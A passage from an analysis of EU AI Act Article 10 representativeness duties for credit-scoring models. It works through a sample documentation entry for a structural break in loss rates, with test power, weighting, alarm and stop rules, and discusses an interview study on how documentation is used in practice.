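|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a major unplanned update before release? | The provider | The bank supervisor | The FDA |
| What can go ahead without a new review? | Planned changes, and changes that do not affect compliance | Non-material changes, some only after advance notice | Changes that follow the plan |
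| Main weakness after a break | No outsider has to check the new data | The old model may stay in use during the review | The plan may not cover the break |

The AI Act allows the fastest response, which is valuable when a scorer is producing thousands of wrong decisions a month. But a badly retrained scorer can reach the market just as fast. Documentation therefore matters more for a scorer than for a capital model, because an authority may not see the documentation until after the scorer has been used to reject many applicants.

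### A file that an assessor can check

The ECB expects a bank's documentation to let a qualified outsider understand a model and replicate its development. The same standard suits representativeness. An assessor should be able to rerun the provider's tests on the stored data and reach a separate judgement. The file should contain:

- the target population and the period for which the provider expects the data to represent it;
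- what the provider assumes has remained stable, and why;
- every test it ran, including those that found nothing, with their power;
- the estimation window and weights, with the results of the main alternatives;
- groups with few recent outcomes;
- the alarm thresholds and the person who has to act on them;
- the conditions under which use stops.

The provider also has to state the largest error that the intended purpose allows, so that an assessor can judge the tests and the data against it. The provider should choose this figure before running the tests, because otherwise it could pick one that the data happen to satisfy.

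Suppose the break in Example A, after 80 of the 100 months, came with a new insolvency law and raised the average loss rate from 1.00% to 1.10%, a break size of 0.5. The lender's entry for its overall loss rate could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population and period | New consumer loans in the home market, months 101 to 112 |
| Assumed stability | The loss rate changed once, when the law took effect, and has been level since. The noise is independent from month to month. |
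| Largest acceptable error | 0.2 percentage points, chosen before the test |
| Test | Chow test at the date of the law, 5% level: z = 2.0, break found. The 95% interval for the rise runs from just above 0 to 0.20 points. |
| Power | 17% for a rise of 0.05 points, 52% for 0.1 points, 98% for 0.2 points |
| Window and weights | All 100 months, with 16% of the weight on the first 80, fixed before the test. Estimated loss rate: 1.08%. |
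| Alternatives | New months only: 1.10%. All months equally: 1.02%. Expected squared errors at break size 0.5: 0.042 for the chosen weights, 0.050 for new months only, 0.170 for equal weights. |
| Thinly covered groups | Self-employed: 12 defaults since the break, relative error 29%. An underwriter reviews every rejection. |
| Alarm | CUSUM of monthly errors, allowance 0.25, limit 5. The head of credit risk decides on a response within ten working days. |
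| Stop | The average loss rate of the last six months exceeds 1.3%, or insolvency law changes again. The head of credit risk suspends the scorer the same day. |

The test detected the break but would have missed it with slightly different data. The lender's estimate would still have been almost the same, because the lender had fixed the weights in advance.

The entry also lets an assessor check whether the data are good enough. The 20 new months alone put the current loss rate between 1.01% and 1.19%, so the estimate of 1.08% is probably off by no more than about 0.1 points, half the acceptable error. If the scorer's purpose allowed an error of only 0.05 points, the same data would not be good enough.

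The stop condition is strict enough to detect a jump in losses but unlikely to halt lending by accident. If the loss rate stays at 1.1%, the six-month average exceeds the 1.3% limit in fewer than one month in 100. If the loss rate jumps to 1.4%, the average has about an 89% chance of exceeding the limit after six months.

### How far the file satisfies Article 10

If data must be representative only when the provider develops the system, this entry can be enough for the overall loss rate. It shows what the lender could know in month 100 and that the likely error was acceptable.

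If the duty applies at market entry, the file has to be up to date on the day of sale. Suppose the sale is six months later, and the loss rate rose by another 0.1 points right after month 100. A test that compares the latest six months with the previous 20 has only a 19% chance of detecting that rise. The provider should still run the test and report its power. But for those six months, the provider's case rests mostly on what it knows about the market, for example that no new law has taken effect and unemployment has not jumped.

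If the duty lasts as long as the system is in use, documentation cannot show that the provider complies on a given day. The alarm takes about 17 months on average to detect a further break of size 0.5, so a provider with perfect records could be in breach for more than a year without knowing it.

If Article 10 requires only a sound procedure, the file contains most of what an authority needs, as long as the provider did what it recorded. If the article requires a result, the file can't guarantee compliance, because later outcomes might show that the loss rate had already reached 1.35% on the day of sale, outside the acceptable error. The power figures show which changes the provider had little chance of detecting, so in that case they would help it argue that state-of-the-art methods could not have detected the change in time.

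Article 10(3) sets requirements only for data sets, so whether the weights can help meet them is a separate legal question. Weights are easier to defend than a correction to the model's output because they determine how much each data set in a combination contributes. The provider's case is stronger if it stores the weights with the records and uses them in training, because the file then describes the data the model learned from.

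### Will anyone use the file?

A critic could object that staff will write such files for auditors and then ignore them. Wang and Groth (2026) give some support for this objection in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*. Between April and December 2025, they and their colleagues interviewed 14 people in the EU whose work involves machine learning and data rules. Five worked at least partly in finance, and four were legal or compliance staff in the audit industry. The interviewees also discussed three invented cases: poor results for a subgroup, a data set of unclear origin, and preparation for an audit.

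Many interviewees said they documented their work afterwards. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. An engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only "when something goes wrong". Tools recorded that a team had started using a longer history of data but not why, and an assessor needs that reason after a structural break.

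Responsibility was often unclear too. In one company, the data team thought the legal department was reviewing its procedures, while the legal department thought the data team was in control. A compliance specialist said that once lawyers had approved a design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. A structural break between reviews could then go unnoticed.

The study is small, and Wang and Groth recruited mainly through professional contacts and industry events. Most interviewees worked for large companies. The researchers could not check the interviewees' accounts against internal records. Many interviewees knew data protection law better than the AI Act, whose high-risk rules did not yet apply. None of the three cases was about a structural break. The interviews show how documentation can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

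The best reply to the objection is to make the file part of the release process. The training program can write the test results and weights into the file automatically, and the release software can reject a new version if an entry is missing or a test has failed. Interviewees asked for similar things, including documentation that is updated along with the data, standard templates and clear responsibilities. A page for each important estimate would also be more useful than a 200-page report. The Commission has to create a simplified documentation form, which may reduce the work for smaller companies. The European Union's amendment extended the use of this form to somewhat larger firms.

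Someone who knows the market has to supply the reasons for assuming that the world has stayed the same, because automation can't. These reasons are the easiest part of the documentation to copy from last year's file. A provider can make copying harder by asking a second person to write down the strongest argument that a break has occurred.

An assessor can test whether anyone uses the file by asking about the most recent alarm and what the responsible person did. With the settings in the sample entry, one monitored series gives a false alarm about once every 12 years. A lender that monitors 24 independent series should therefore expect about two false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A file with no alarms in three years would be very unlikely unless the lender had stopped checking the series.
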